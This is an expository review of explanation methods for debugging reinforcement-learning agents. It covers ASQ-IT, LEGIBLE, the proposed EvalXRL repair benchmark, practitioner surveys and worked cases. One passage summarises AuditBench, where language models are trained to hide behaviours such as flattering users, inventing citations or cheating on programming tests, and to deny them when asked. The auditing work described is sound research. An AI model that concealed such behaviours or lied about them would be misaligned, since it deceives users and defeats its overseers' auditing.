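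The generated frames revealed the fault because they never moved the faulty agent's ship. The agent couldn't see the ship, so moving it would not have changed the agent's action. Huber and colleagues later observed the same pattern with a similar agent. Both their generator and the older one sometimes altered the normal agent's ship but did not move the ship hidden from the faulty agent. Real frames were realistic but hid the fault, because they differ from each other in many ways at once and the ship had often moved for unrelated reasons.

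This fault suited the explanation unusually well because counterfactual states show what an agent responds to, and this agent failed to respond to something on the screen. A badly chosen reward would not leave an agent unresponsive in this way. Olson and colleagues also used a different generator setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its frames easier to see, so the setting may account for some of the visible difference between the agents.

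### Searching for clips with ASQ-IT

A developer with a theory about a fault needs to test it, and a fixed set of clips may not contain the right case. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a system that lets users search an agent's recorded play. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The system translates the request into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, a user of a highway driving game might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4, and stays behind another car throughout:

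$$(\varphi_s \wedge \varphi_c) \wedge X(\varphi_c \, U \, \varphi_e).$$

Here $\varphi_s$ is the starting condition (lane 1), $\varphi_c$ is the condition that must keep holding (behind a car), and $\varphi_e$ is the end condition (lane 4). $X$ means "from the next step" and $U$ means "until". The program reads the recording forwards until it finds the end of a match, then reads backwards to find the start.

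The researchers tested ASQ-IT on an agent with a planted trigger. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with a fixed list of 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. After practising on another faulty agent, they watched two clips of the crashing agent, proposed possible triggers, and checked them with their tool.

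| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| First hypotheses included the exact trigger | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Average score for first hypotheses (0 to 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Final answer was the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average score for final answer (0 to 3) | 1.88 | 1.4 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better hypotheses, but the ASQ-IT group did better in the end. The early difference is weak direct evidence about the tools, because both groups had just watched the same two clips. It may be due to chance, or practising with HIGHLIGHTS may have encouraged people to stay close to what they had seen. Three ASQ-IT users proposed causes that had not come up, such as the agent's speed.

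The later reversal is also weak evidence. If the tools made no difference, ASQ-IT users would still do at least this much better on the final answer about 32% of the time. The scoring also exaggerates the change. People could earn 2 points for listing the right trigger among several hypotheses, as three of the HIGHLIGHTS users did, but the final answer had to name a single trigger and could not earn 2 points.

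Participants' comments while working are more informative. HIGHLIGHTS users complained that they could not search for cases that would disprove a theory, and three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one. Their clips often showed moments close to a crash but not the event that triggered it. ASQ-IT users could request clips of the agent above a car in other lanes and check whether it still lost control.

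### Repairing agents with their own rules

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) present LEGIBLE, a method that finds weaknesses in agents and improves the agents without retraining them. They did not plant any faults, so the weaknesses it finds arose during ordinary training.

LEGIBLE first records 600 episodes and extracts simple rules from the agent's choices, using LIME to favour the features that most influence those choices. One rule from a Pac-Man agent was "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". The developer then supplies a symmetry of the game, such as that rotating the maze should rotate the correct move. LEGIBLE uses this symmetry to derive similar rules for east, south and west, then makes the agent follow them while it plays. If the agent's average reward rises significantly, it had probably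 learned the correct behaviour in one direction but not in the others.

The researchers tried this on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets they tested revealed a weakness. Combining the successful sets raised the average reward in every task, from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6 in the full-sized Pac-Man level and from 48.1 to 193.8 in one highway task. Training the agents for twice as long gave averages of only 1,552.4 and 74.3 in those two tasks.

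The repairs are real, but they are weaker evidence that the extracted rules explain the faults. Tappler and colleagues also tested random rules of similar length, which revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE's rules in three of the five driving tasks. A rule can evidently improve an agent without describing anything the agent has learned. Much of the benefit in Pac-Man must come from the symmetry, which the developer already knew, and no one had to understand the rules for the repair to work. The researchers did not compare LEGIBLE with other explanation methods.

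### EvalXRL: scoring the repaired agent

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would make this comparison. The debugging measures that Gyevnar and Towers list all require predictions, whereas EvalXRL requires a working agent. A language model that can write and run code, called the coder, receives a broken agent and one explanation method. The coder can read the source code, run experiments, use the method as often as its budget allows, and retrain the agent. A separate program that the coder can't alter then measures how well the repaired agent performs.

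The paper, from August 2026, describes a design and has no results. The researchers have left the pilot run to a follow-up paper.

If $P$ stands for an agent's performance, the repair score is

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right).$$

$P_{\text{broken}}$ is the performance before the repair, $P_{\text{post}}$ the performance after it, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ the performance of an agent that never had the fault. The clip sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. For example, if the broken agent scores 20 points, the clean agent scores 100, and the coder's repair brings the broken agent to 70, the repair score is $(70-20)/(100-20) = 0.625$.

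Much of that may come from the coder's own skill, so the researchers also run the test without an explanation method. If the coder gets the agent to 60 points in that run, the repair score is 0.5, and the explanation method has added 0.125. This difference is the benchmark's main result for each method. In a further control, the researchers tell the coder in plain words what the fault is, which separates the difficulty of finding the fault from that of fixing it.

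The planned faults cover three tasks:

| Task | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Collecting treasure on a 6-by-6 grid | Training treats large and small treasures as equal; a penalty makes it pay to hover near small treasures; the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99; the reward for a large treasure is 1.5 instead of 10 |
| Cooling a data centre | The agent trained on summer weather but runs in winter; a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high; the agent saves energy for a moment by switching settings back and forth, and breaks the temperature limits |
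| Controlling traffic lights | The agent trained on quiet roads but runs at rush hour; it switches the lights back and forth, which raises the flow per second but lengthens the queues |

Such faults can be hard to recognise from behaviour. An agent with a discount factor of 0.3 values a treasure worth 10 that takes five steps to reach at only $10 \times 0.3^4 = 0.08$, so it prefers a treasure worth 1 that is one step away. With a factor of 0.99, it would value the distant treasure at 9.6. An agent whose reward for large treasures is too small might behave in much the same way but need a different repair.

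Rachum and colleagues plan to begin with three or four explanation methods. Their candidates include reward decomposition, counterfactuals, saliency maps, VIPER and HIGHLIGHTS.

### Hypotheses about ranking and harm

The researchers' main hypothesis is that different methods will help with different faults, so that nobody can rank the methods on a single scale. They would test this by looking for an interaction between method and fault. If $y_{mf}$ is the average repair score of method $m$ on fault $f$, the interaction is what remains after removing the method's average $\bar y_m$ and the fault's average $\bar y_f$:

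$$y_{mf} - \bar y_m - \bar y_f + \bar y,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of all the scores. Suppose reward bars score 0.9 on a reward fault and 0.3 on a faulty sensor, and saliency maps score 0.3 and 0.9. Both methods average 0.6, every interaction is 0.3 or −0.3, and the better method depends entirely on the fault.

However, methods can sometimes be ranked despite an interaction. If the bars scored 0.8 and 0.4 on two faults and the maps scored 0.4 and 0.2, the interactions would be 0.05 or −0.05, but the bars would still be better for both faults. To support their conclusion, the researchers would have to show that the order of the methods reverses from one fault to another.

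They also expect the coder to sometimes fall short of a perfect repair even when it has the correct diagnosis, because an agent can be harder to fix than to diagnose.

The researchers' most surprising prediction is that at least one method will lead the coder to make a significantly worse repair than it would have made alone. This could happen when an explanation is accurate but irrelevant to the fault. For example, a saliency map of the short-sighted treasure hunter might correctly show that it responds to small treasures nearby. A coder might then lower the reward for small treasures without changing the discount factor. To detect harm, the researchers would use the unclipped score, because clipping would count a repair that makes the agent worse as 0.

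Detecting harm would take more than their stated minimum of six runs per combination of method and fault. With six pairs of runs, the smallest p-value that one of their suggested tests can give is $1/64$, or about 0.016. Four methods and nine faults make 36 combinations, so if only one were harmful, their correction for multiple tests would require a p-value of at most $0.05/36$, or about 0.0014, which takes at least ten pairs. They intend to set the final number after the pilot.

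### Evidence from language models

Two studies of language models have included similar large-scale tests, and their results make it plausible that explanations either do harm or help slightly.

For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. Another language model questioned each one and listed ten guesses at its behaviour. With chat alone, it found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time.

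The best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the target model to complete, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity were less effective. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to investigate, but on the hardest, 9 of the 12 tools tested did worse than ordinary chat. A tool that altered the model's activity to make it more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

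Tools could also produce the right evidence without helping the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use them, followed false leads, or did not recognise what it had found. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

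Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much a tool adds to what an investigator can learn from ordinary examples. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule about one to four of ten listed facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower. They also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

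| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation learned | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a more elaborate gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the gradient methods consistently beat the examples alone, usually by three to five percentage points. Other tools that read the network mostly distinguished one fact from another, rather than detecting whether the model used it. The false explanations lowered accuracy by about two points, which is within the margin of error, but the investigator mentioned the irrelevant facts significantly more often than chance.

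RelP appears to help more with identifying which facts the model uses than with making predictions. For models without an explanation, it raised the score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predictions improved less because the investigator still had to work out the exact thresholds. A repair benchmark could show a similar gap, with explanations improving diagnosis more than repair.

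Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the best achievable accuracy, $D$ the examples, $V$ the model's own explanation and $W$ the tool's output. $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds to the rest about the answer $Y$ to a new case $X$. Because the lower limit is zero, extra information cannot harm an ideal investigator, who would ignore anything useless. The harm in AuditBench therefore came from how a real investigator used the tools, and any harm that EvalXRL finds would have the same cause.

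The models tested were language models, and several of the tools have no close counterpart among explanation methods for reinforcement-learning agents. But the results support including a strong baseline that uses no explanation method, as Rachum and colleagues plan to do.

### Objections to the repair benchmark

The planted faults are artificial. Real projects also have corrupted data, mismatched software versions and bugs specific to their own code. Some of the planted faults may be too easy for a coder that can read the source. A discount factor of 0.3 is unusual enough that a good programmer might correct it without running the agent, and an explanation method can add little if the coder already scores 0.95 alone. Faults with no error in the code, such as the change from summer to winter, should be better tests.

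Language models may also have memorized common bugs from their training data. In a related field, Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the parts of a well-known circuit in a language model from memory. Comparing each method with the coder working alone partly corrects for this, since the coder has the same memory in both runs, but an explanation still has less room to help when the coder already remembers the bug. Rachum and colleagues plan to check whether the coder can name a fault from a description alone, and to add new combinations of faults that it is unlikely to have seen.

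The coder also differs from a human developer. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a person, so the benchmark can at least filter out poor methods. That is doubtful for methods designed for people to watch, because a person might see from a HIGHLIGHTS film that a car keeps drifting towards the barrier, while a coder that works mainly with text might miss it. Rachum and colleagues propose comparing the coder's verdicts with those of about 12 people with programming experience. Even if the verdicts differed, the results would matter to developers who already leave debugging to language models.

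Finally, the coder receives each method as a bundle of papers, instructions, examples and software, and a better bundle could raise the same method's score. AuditBench suggests that this effect can be large. When the investigator wrote its own openings for the target model to complete, it did no better than with ordinary chat, but when another model wrote them, the same technique became the best tool in the study. Rachum and colleagues would publish every bundle, let the inventors of each method submit their own, and compare a detailed version with a minimal one. If the two versions of reward decomposition differed in score by more than reward decomposition and saliency maps do, the ranking would mostly reflect the quality of the bundles.

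## How practitioners choose

In the repair tests, researchers assigned each developer an explanation method. Few researchers have studied how developers choose one for themselves at work. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning in general, where the model is usually a classifier.

### Who uses explanations at work

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The most common users were engineers debugging models they had built. People affected by a model's decisions rarely saw an explanation.

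Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. None of the interviewees had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole, although some had studied such methods. HIGHLIGHTS and VIPER are methods of this kind.

Organisations generally treated subject experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation, and some had experts check explanations before users saw them. Experts doing this check will reject a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something foolish. The interviews are also seven years old and provide little evidence about agents. Bhatt and colleagues list applications including loan repayment, smile detection and sentiment analysis, but describe none of them as reinforcement learning.

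A newer survey in *Position* covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was again the most popular category, used by 71%, but respondents named 16 different techniques within it. They chose methods mainly because they were easy to implement or well documented (53%) or because they were popular (47%). Only 29% mentioned rigorous research.

To check their explanations, 44% of respondents compared them with expert knowledge and 12% ran user studies. Almost a quarter either did not check whether the explanations were faithful or assumed that they were. Although 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, about three quarters found the methods moderately or significantly helpful.

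Those who had benefited may have been more willing to answer the survey, and they may have been wrong about the benefit. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommenders, cites work by Kaur and colleagues showing that data scientists often trusted explanation tools too much and misused them. It also cites Cools, who conducted 22 interviews at the BBC and found that the broadcaster's policies called for explainability but teams interpreted the requirement differently.

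### What people who build agents report

The most direct evidence about reinforcement learning comes from ten half-hour interviews in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*. The interviewees worked on recommender systems, game bots, self-driving cars, a wind farm and research. All of them used explanation methods frequently, so the interviews cannot show how common that is.

Two interviewees described using explanations to fix their agents. One team's self-driving car kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the agent was treating a roundabout as an ordinary junction and looking for traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another developer used saliency maps on a StarCraft II agent and found that it was responding to irrelevant background. The developer suspected that an extra reward was misleading the agent, changed the algorithm,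 and reported that the change worked.

Other developers had worse experiences. One had approximated an agent with a decision tree, which produced explanations such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B", but its explanations of more sophisticated moves were obviously wrong. Another worked with a system trained on explanations written by people. Its explanation for why a car had accelerated was that the next light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer doubted that the agent could reason like that and suspected that the car sped up because the road went downhill.

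The developer's account may be right, but it is also a guess. Driving the car along a flat road with the same traffic light would have tested both accounts. The interviews don't mention such a test. Developers apparently often rejected an explanation because it did not fit what they believed the agent could do.

Wu and colleagues, who conducted the interviews, then tested their own system, LangXRL, with seven developers. They overrode the agents' choices at ten moments in a driving task and asked the developers to report abnormal decisions. The developers found 87% of the planted errors (61 of 70) with LangXRL and 66% with a system that imitates explanations written by people. The study had no group that only watched the agents, so the developers might have found many of the errors without either system.

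Ordinary debugging tools are another alternative. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) presents a tool that monitors training and warns of likely faults. Participants in its evaluation said that bugs in these programs are hard to find because the code keeps running while the agent learns badly. They valued the warnings, and one said the training plots were useful even when a warning was a false alarm.

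Developers of language-model agents have similar problems. *XAgen* (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational company who work with teams of such agents. All of them said the existing logs and interfaces were hard to learn, and one had noticed that agents often carry on after something has clearly gone wrong. These agents differ from the ones in most explanation studies, but their developers also need to find the step where things first went wrong.

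### When explanations disagree

People who use several explanation methods soon find that the results conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviewees cared most about which features came top, followed by whether a feature counted for or against the prediction and how the top features were ordered. All but one thought that the scores themselves were not comparable, since each method has its own scale. Krishna and colleagues turned these views into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

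$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Suppose one method ranks the power pill, the ghosts and the row of normal pills as the most important features at the Ms. Pac-Man junction, in that order. Another ranks the power pill, the score display and the ghosts. They share two of three features, so their agreement is 0.67. A stricter measure counts only shared features ranked in the same position and gives 0.33.

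On a model that sorts news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001. LIME and SHAP scored large patches of the image and the gradient methods scored single pixels, which may explain some of the difference. Developers of agents that play from pixels also have to choose between scoring patches and scoring single pixels.

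In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When the two explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time it was available and a method called Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. In 33% of cases, they chose a method because it had a better theory or was more recent. In 32%, they chose the explanation that fitted their intuition better, and in 23%, their reason was that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data.

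Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or showed no way of resolving disagreements between explanation methods. That figure comes from only 14 people, those who said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. Calling all the rules arbitrary is also too harsh, because a developer who wants credits that add up to the whole output has a good reason to prefer Shapley values.

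*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement that a model was trained to produce is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### A late skill in a fighting game

Xiong and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of an explanation method used on a commercial agent. Their company, NetEase, uses reinforcement learning to train bots for its online games. When a bot behaved oddly, engineers used to guess the cause, run an experiment and adjust the training. Each round took a long time because training is slow. Success also depended heavily on the engineer's experience.

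The case comes from *Naraka: Bladepoint*, a multiplayer fighting game. Expert players use a skill called ShengLong immediately after a left attack, but the bots usually made two left attacks first.

The engineers analysed the bots with TabularSHAP, the company's own attribution method. They first examined which factors led bots to use the ShengLong skill across many recorded fights. The top five were whether the skill was available, the bot's position in a sequence of moves, its health, whether another skill was available, and whether the opponent was on the ground. The engineers found these factors sensible and concluded that the agent was working normally overall.

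They then examined one fight in which the bot made a left attack at step 10, another at step 11, and used ShengLong at step 12. They asked why it had not used ShengLong at step 11. The strongest factor against the skill was an input that wrongly marked it as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the software failed to recognise that the bot was still on the ground, so it marked ShengLong as unavailable. Once they fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert combination.

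The diagnosis is convincing because the repair changed the bots' behaviour as expected. Attribution also suited the fault, because it scores inputs and a wrong input had caused the problem. With hundreds of inputs to check, even a pointer to the right one could save a lot of time.

However, the case gives little evidence of how often TabularSHAP helps. Its inventors chose the example and do not report how many other problems they tried it on. One success is compatible with a success rate of 90% or 2%. They also did not compare it with another method or with ordinary debugging. An engineer who thought to print the availability marker at step 11 would have found the same clue. If the game prevents bots from using skills marked as unavailable, almost any reasonable method should have identified that marker.

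In the first stage of the analysis, the overall pattern matched the engineers' intuition even though the bug was still there, which made the agent seem to be working correctly when it was not.

### Software that offers several methods

Practitioners who wanted to try several methods used to need a separate program for each. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, present EARL, a Python library with four ways of producing counterfactual states. They tested it in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent receives 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each of five stations, and moves up to ten bikes at a time from one station to another.

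One of the four methods adapts Huber and colleagues' generator from images to lists of numbers. The other three are versions of RACCER, which searches the simulator for a reachable state where the agent would act differently. The basic version explores a tree of possible actions. RACCER-Advance uses a faster evolutionary search to find what could change in the future, and RACCER-Rewind starts a few steps back to find what would have had to happen differently.

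| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 14 to 16 hours | Under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

The generator has to be trained first, so it saves time over RACCER-Advance only after about 1,400 explanations. In 18% of cases it also produced impossible states, such as a station with more bikes than it can hold. RACCER avoids these because it takes its states from the simulator, but Gajcin and colleagues first had to modify the simulator so it could restart from any state.

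Even the basic version of RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features on average. A user told that the agent would have acted differently if 12 features had changed may still not know which of them mattered. The researchers did not test the explanations on people, which they name as a limitation.

Advice for robotics also goes further than the evidence supports. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) recommends different explanations for each phase of a project, using a forestry robot as an example. Specialists developing the agent should get readable models, decision rules and counterfactuals, and experts deciding whether it is ready should get summaries of its policy. For end users, the paper suggests saliency maps, short texts and visual or spoken signals.

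The division by phase is sensible, but suggesting saliency maps for end users conflicts with the evidence. In user studies, lay people gained little from these maps. One developer interviewed for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* had to explain how the maps worked at every presentation, and said that even people who understood them could not easily see how the highlighted objects affected the decision.

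### Trying several methods on one problem

Using several methods makes sense when they answer different questions. For the fighting bot, an attribution can identify the input that kept it from using the ShengLong skill, and a simulation can show whether using the skill earlier would have won more fights. Reward bars and videos of alternative outcomes seem to complement each other in the same way.

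The danger is that one of the methods will produce a false account that happens to sound right. If five methods each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one would is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 0.67.$$

A developer who tries all five methods and keeps the most satisfying explanation could easily end up with a false one. Colleagues who see only that explanation can't know that the other four methods gave different ones.

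Real methods are not independent, and related ones often fail for the same reason. This makes it less likely that at least one of the five misleads the developer, but it also makes a false account look better supported when one occurs. In the extreme case, all five would produce the same false account 20% of the time. Agreement among three attribution methods with the same reference state is therefore closer to the evidence of one method than to that of three independent ones.

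Testing predictions is a better safeguard than agreement. Suppose the developer derives five yes-or-no predictions from each account before testing it, and a false account gets each one right by luck half the time. A false account then has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five tests. The chance that any of the five methods produces a plausible false account that also passes falls from 67% to about 3%. This works only if the predictions are risky, because a false account can easily pass a test whose result anyone could predict.

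The developer should also record which methods they tried and what each one suggested. Rachum and colleagues propose a more formal version of this for their repair benchmark, giving the coder several methods at once and using Shapley values to divide credit for the repair among the methods.

### Matching methods to questions

Before running anything, a developer has to decide which methods could answer the question. In the 2023 review *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, Yanzhe Bekkemoen recommends methods for different questions and stresses that no single method suits everyone. The table gives some of the recommendations.

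| Question | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| How does the agent behave in general? | HIGHLIGHTS, or VIPER for more detail |
| What does it do in a certain kind of situation? | Descriptions of the policy in ordinary language |
| Why did it do that? | SARFA for the influence of inputs; reward decomposition for expected rewards |
| Why didn't it do something else? | Reward decomposition, comparisons of outcomes, or a path through VIPER's tree |
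| What if the situation were different? | Generated counterfactual states, causal models or decision trees |

The table helps practitioners avoid obvious mismatches, such as using a saliency map to find out what an agent expects to gain later. But the recommendations within each row have weaker support. Bekkemoen chose methods that had "stood the test of time", which mainly means that other researchers had extended them. Such extensions are some evidence that a method works as described, but they also resemble the popularity that guided almost half the practitioners in the survey. They do not show that people answer "why" questions better with SARFA than with another attribution method.

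### A worked choice for one failing agent

Suppose an agent like the one in the bike-sharing simulation works well on ordinary days but leaves station S4 short of bikes on holidays, and an engineer has a day to find out why. The failure and the results below are made up.

The engineer first writes down the question, "Why doesn't the agent send more bikes to S4 on holiday mornings?" Only the engineer will use the answer, and only to make a repair, so a chart that is accurate but hard to read is acceptable. City officials deciding whether to keep the system would need a different kind of explanation. No experiment can settle which question to ask, but writing it down early makes it harder to replace later with one that a method happens to answer.

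The next step is to rule out methods that need access the engineer doesn't have. This agent has action probabilities and an estimate of each state's value, but no Q-values, so HIGHLIGHTS and SARFA are out unless the engineer estimates Q-values by simulation. The usefulness of reward decomposition depends on how the reward is split. The agent loses 100 points for each missing bike and only 0.01 for each bike it moves, so a chart with one bar for shortages and one for transport would show almost nothing but shortages. Splitting the shortages by station would be much more informative.

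The engineer picks three different kinds of method from those that remain: simulated alternatives, Shapley values for the inputs, and a forecast of shortages at each station. The number is a judgement based on the time available. The decision to use different kinds is better supported than the number, because many attribution methods are versions of the same calculation.

The simulated alternatives come first because they can show whether the agent made a mistake. The engineer restarts each of 200 holiday mornings twice, once with the agent's choice and once with eight bikes sent to S4. If the transfer prevents two shortages on average, the agent is giving up about 200 points each morning. If it makes no difference, the agent was right to save its bikes for another station, and the other two methods would be explaining a fault that doesn't exist.

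If the transfer helps, the engineer makes predictions from the other results and from a rival idea that came from just watching the agent.

| Source | Account | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | The agent hardly uses the input that marks holidays | Switching that input will rarely change its transfers |
| Forecast by station | The agent underestimates holiday demand at S4 | Its forecasts will be accurate on ordinary days and too low on holidays |
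| Watching the agent | Station S2, the usual source of bikes, runs out on holidays | Adding bikes to S2 will make the agent send more to S4 |

The first two accounts could both be true, and both would be reasons to train the agent on more holidays. The third would require a different fix. The engineer tests all three predictions on new mornings that were not used to produce the explanations. The Amidar experiment by Atrey and colleagues is good evidence for taking this step, since a pattern seen in ordinary play largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

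The engineer can then test the methods by planting a fault. Amitai and colleagues built their faulty driving agent by combining two trained agents, and the engineer can do something similar without new training by having a healthy agent hand control to an older, weaker version of itself on rainy days. If the Shapley values for this combined agent don't point to the rain, the engineer has less reason to believe what they indicate about holidays. If they do point to the rain, the evidence is encouraging but limited, since the real fault may be harder to detect.

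The last comparison is with only watching the agent. A colleague who has spent an afternoon watching recordings and the engineer who has studied the explanations each predict whether the agent will send bikes to S4 in 50 new situations. The colleague gets 33 right and the engineer 41. Only the engineer is right in ten situations, and only the colleague in two. If they were equally good at predicting, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This result favours the explanations, although the engineer may just be better at the task. The evidence for including this comparison is strong, because several user studies would have been misleading without a baseline.

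Finally, the engineer retrains the agent on more holidays and counts the shortages at S4. As at NetEase, a successful repair would be better evidence for the diagnosis than anyone's confidence in the charts, but it would not be conclusive, because extra training can improve an agent for other reasons. Training a second agent for the same extra time on ordinary days would help separate the effect of the holiday data from the effect of more training.

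### Using a readable policy from the start

Many of these steps are necessary only because nobody can read the original policy. *Position* accepts the common view that people should prefer readable models when feasible, and Bekkemoen recommends more research on readable agents. If a small decision tree runs the bike-sharing scheme, the engineer can follow the exact rule that kept bikes away from S4. The rule can't misrepresent the agent, because the agent uses it to choose its actions. A tree extracted with VIPER has this advantage only if it replaces the original policy.

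The bike-sharing agent is a good candidate because its inputs already have names that people understand. The engineer could train a small tree and compare its results with the network's over the same simulated days. If the network loses 400 points a day and the tree loses 430, the tree results in 0.3 more missing bikes a day, ignoring the tiny cost of transport. The operator can then decide whether a readable policy is worth that difference.

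Using readable programs sacrifices more performance on some tasks, such as Seaquest, where none of Kohler and colleagues' programs reached the target score. A company may also not want to replace a working agent. Bekkemoen accepts that separate explanation methods are useful for agents already in operation.

A readable rule also does not always reveal the fault. A readable version of the fighting bot might have contained the rule "if ShengLong is unavailable, make another left attack". The rule is sensible, so the engineers would still have had to discover that the game was wrongly marking the skill as unavailable.
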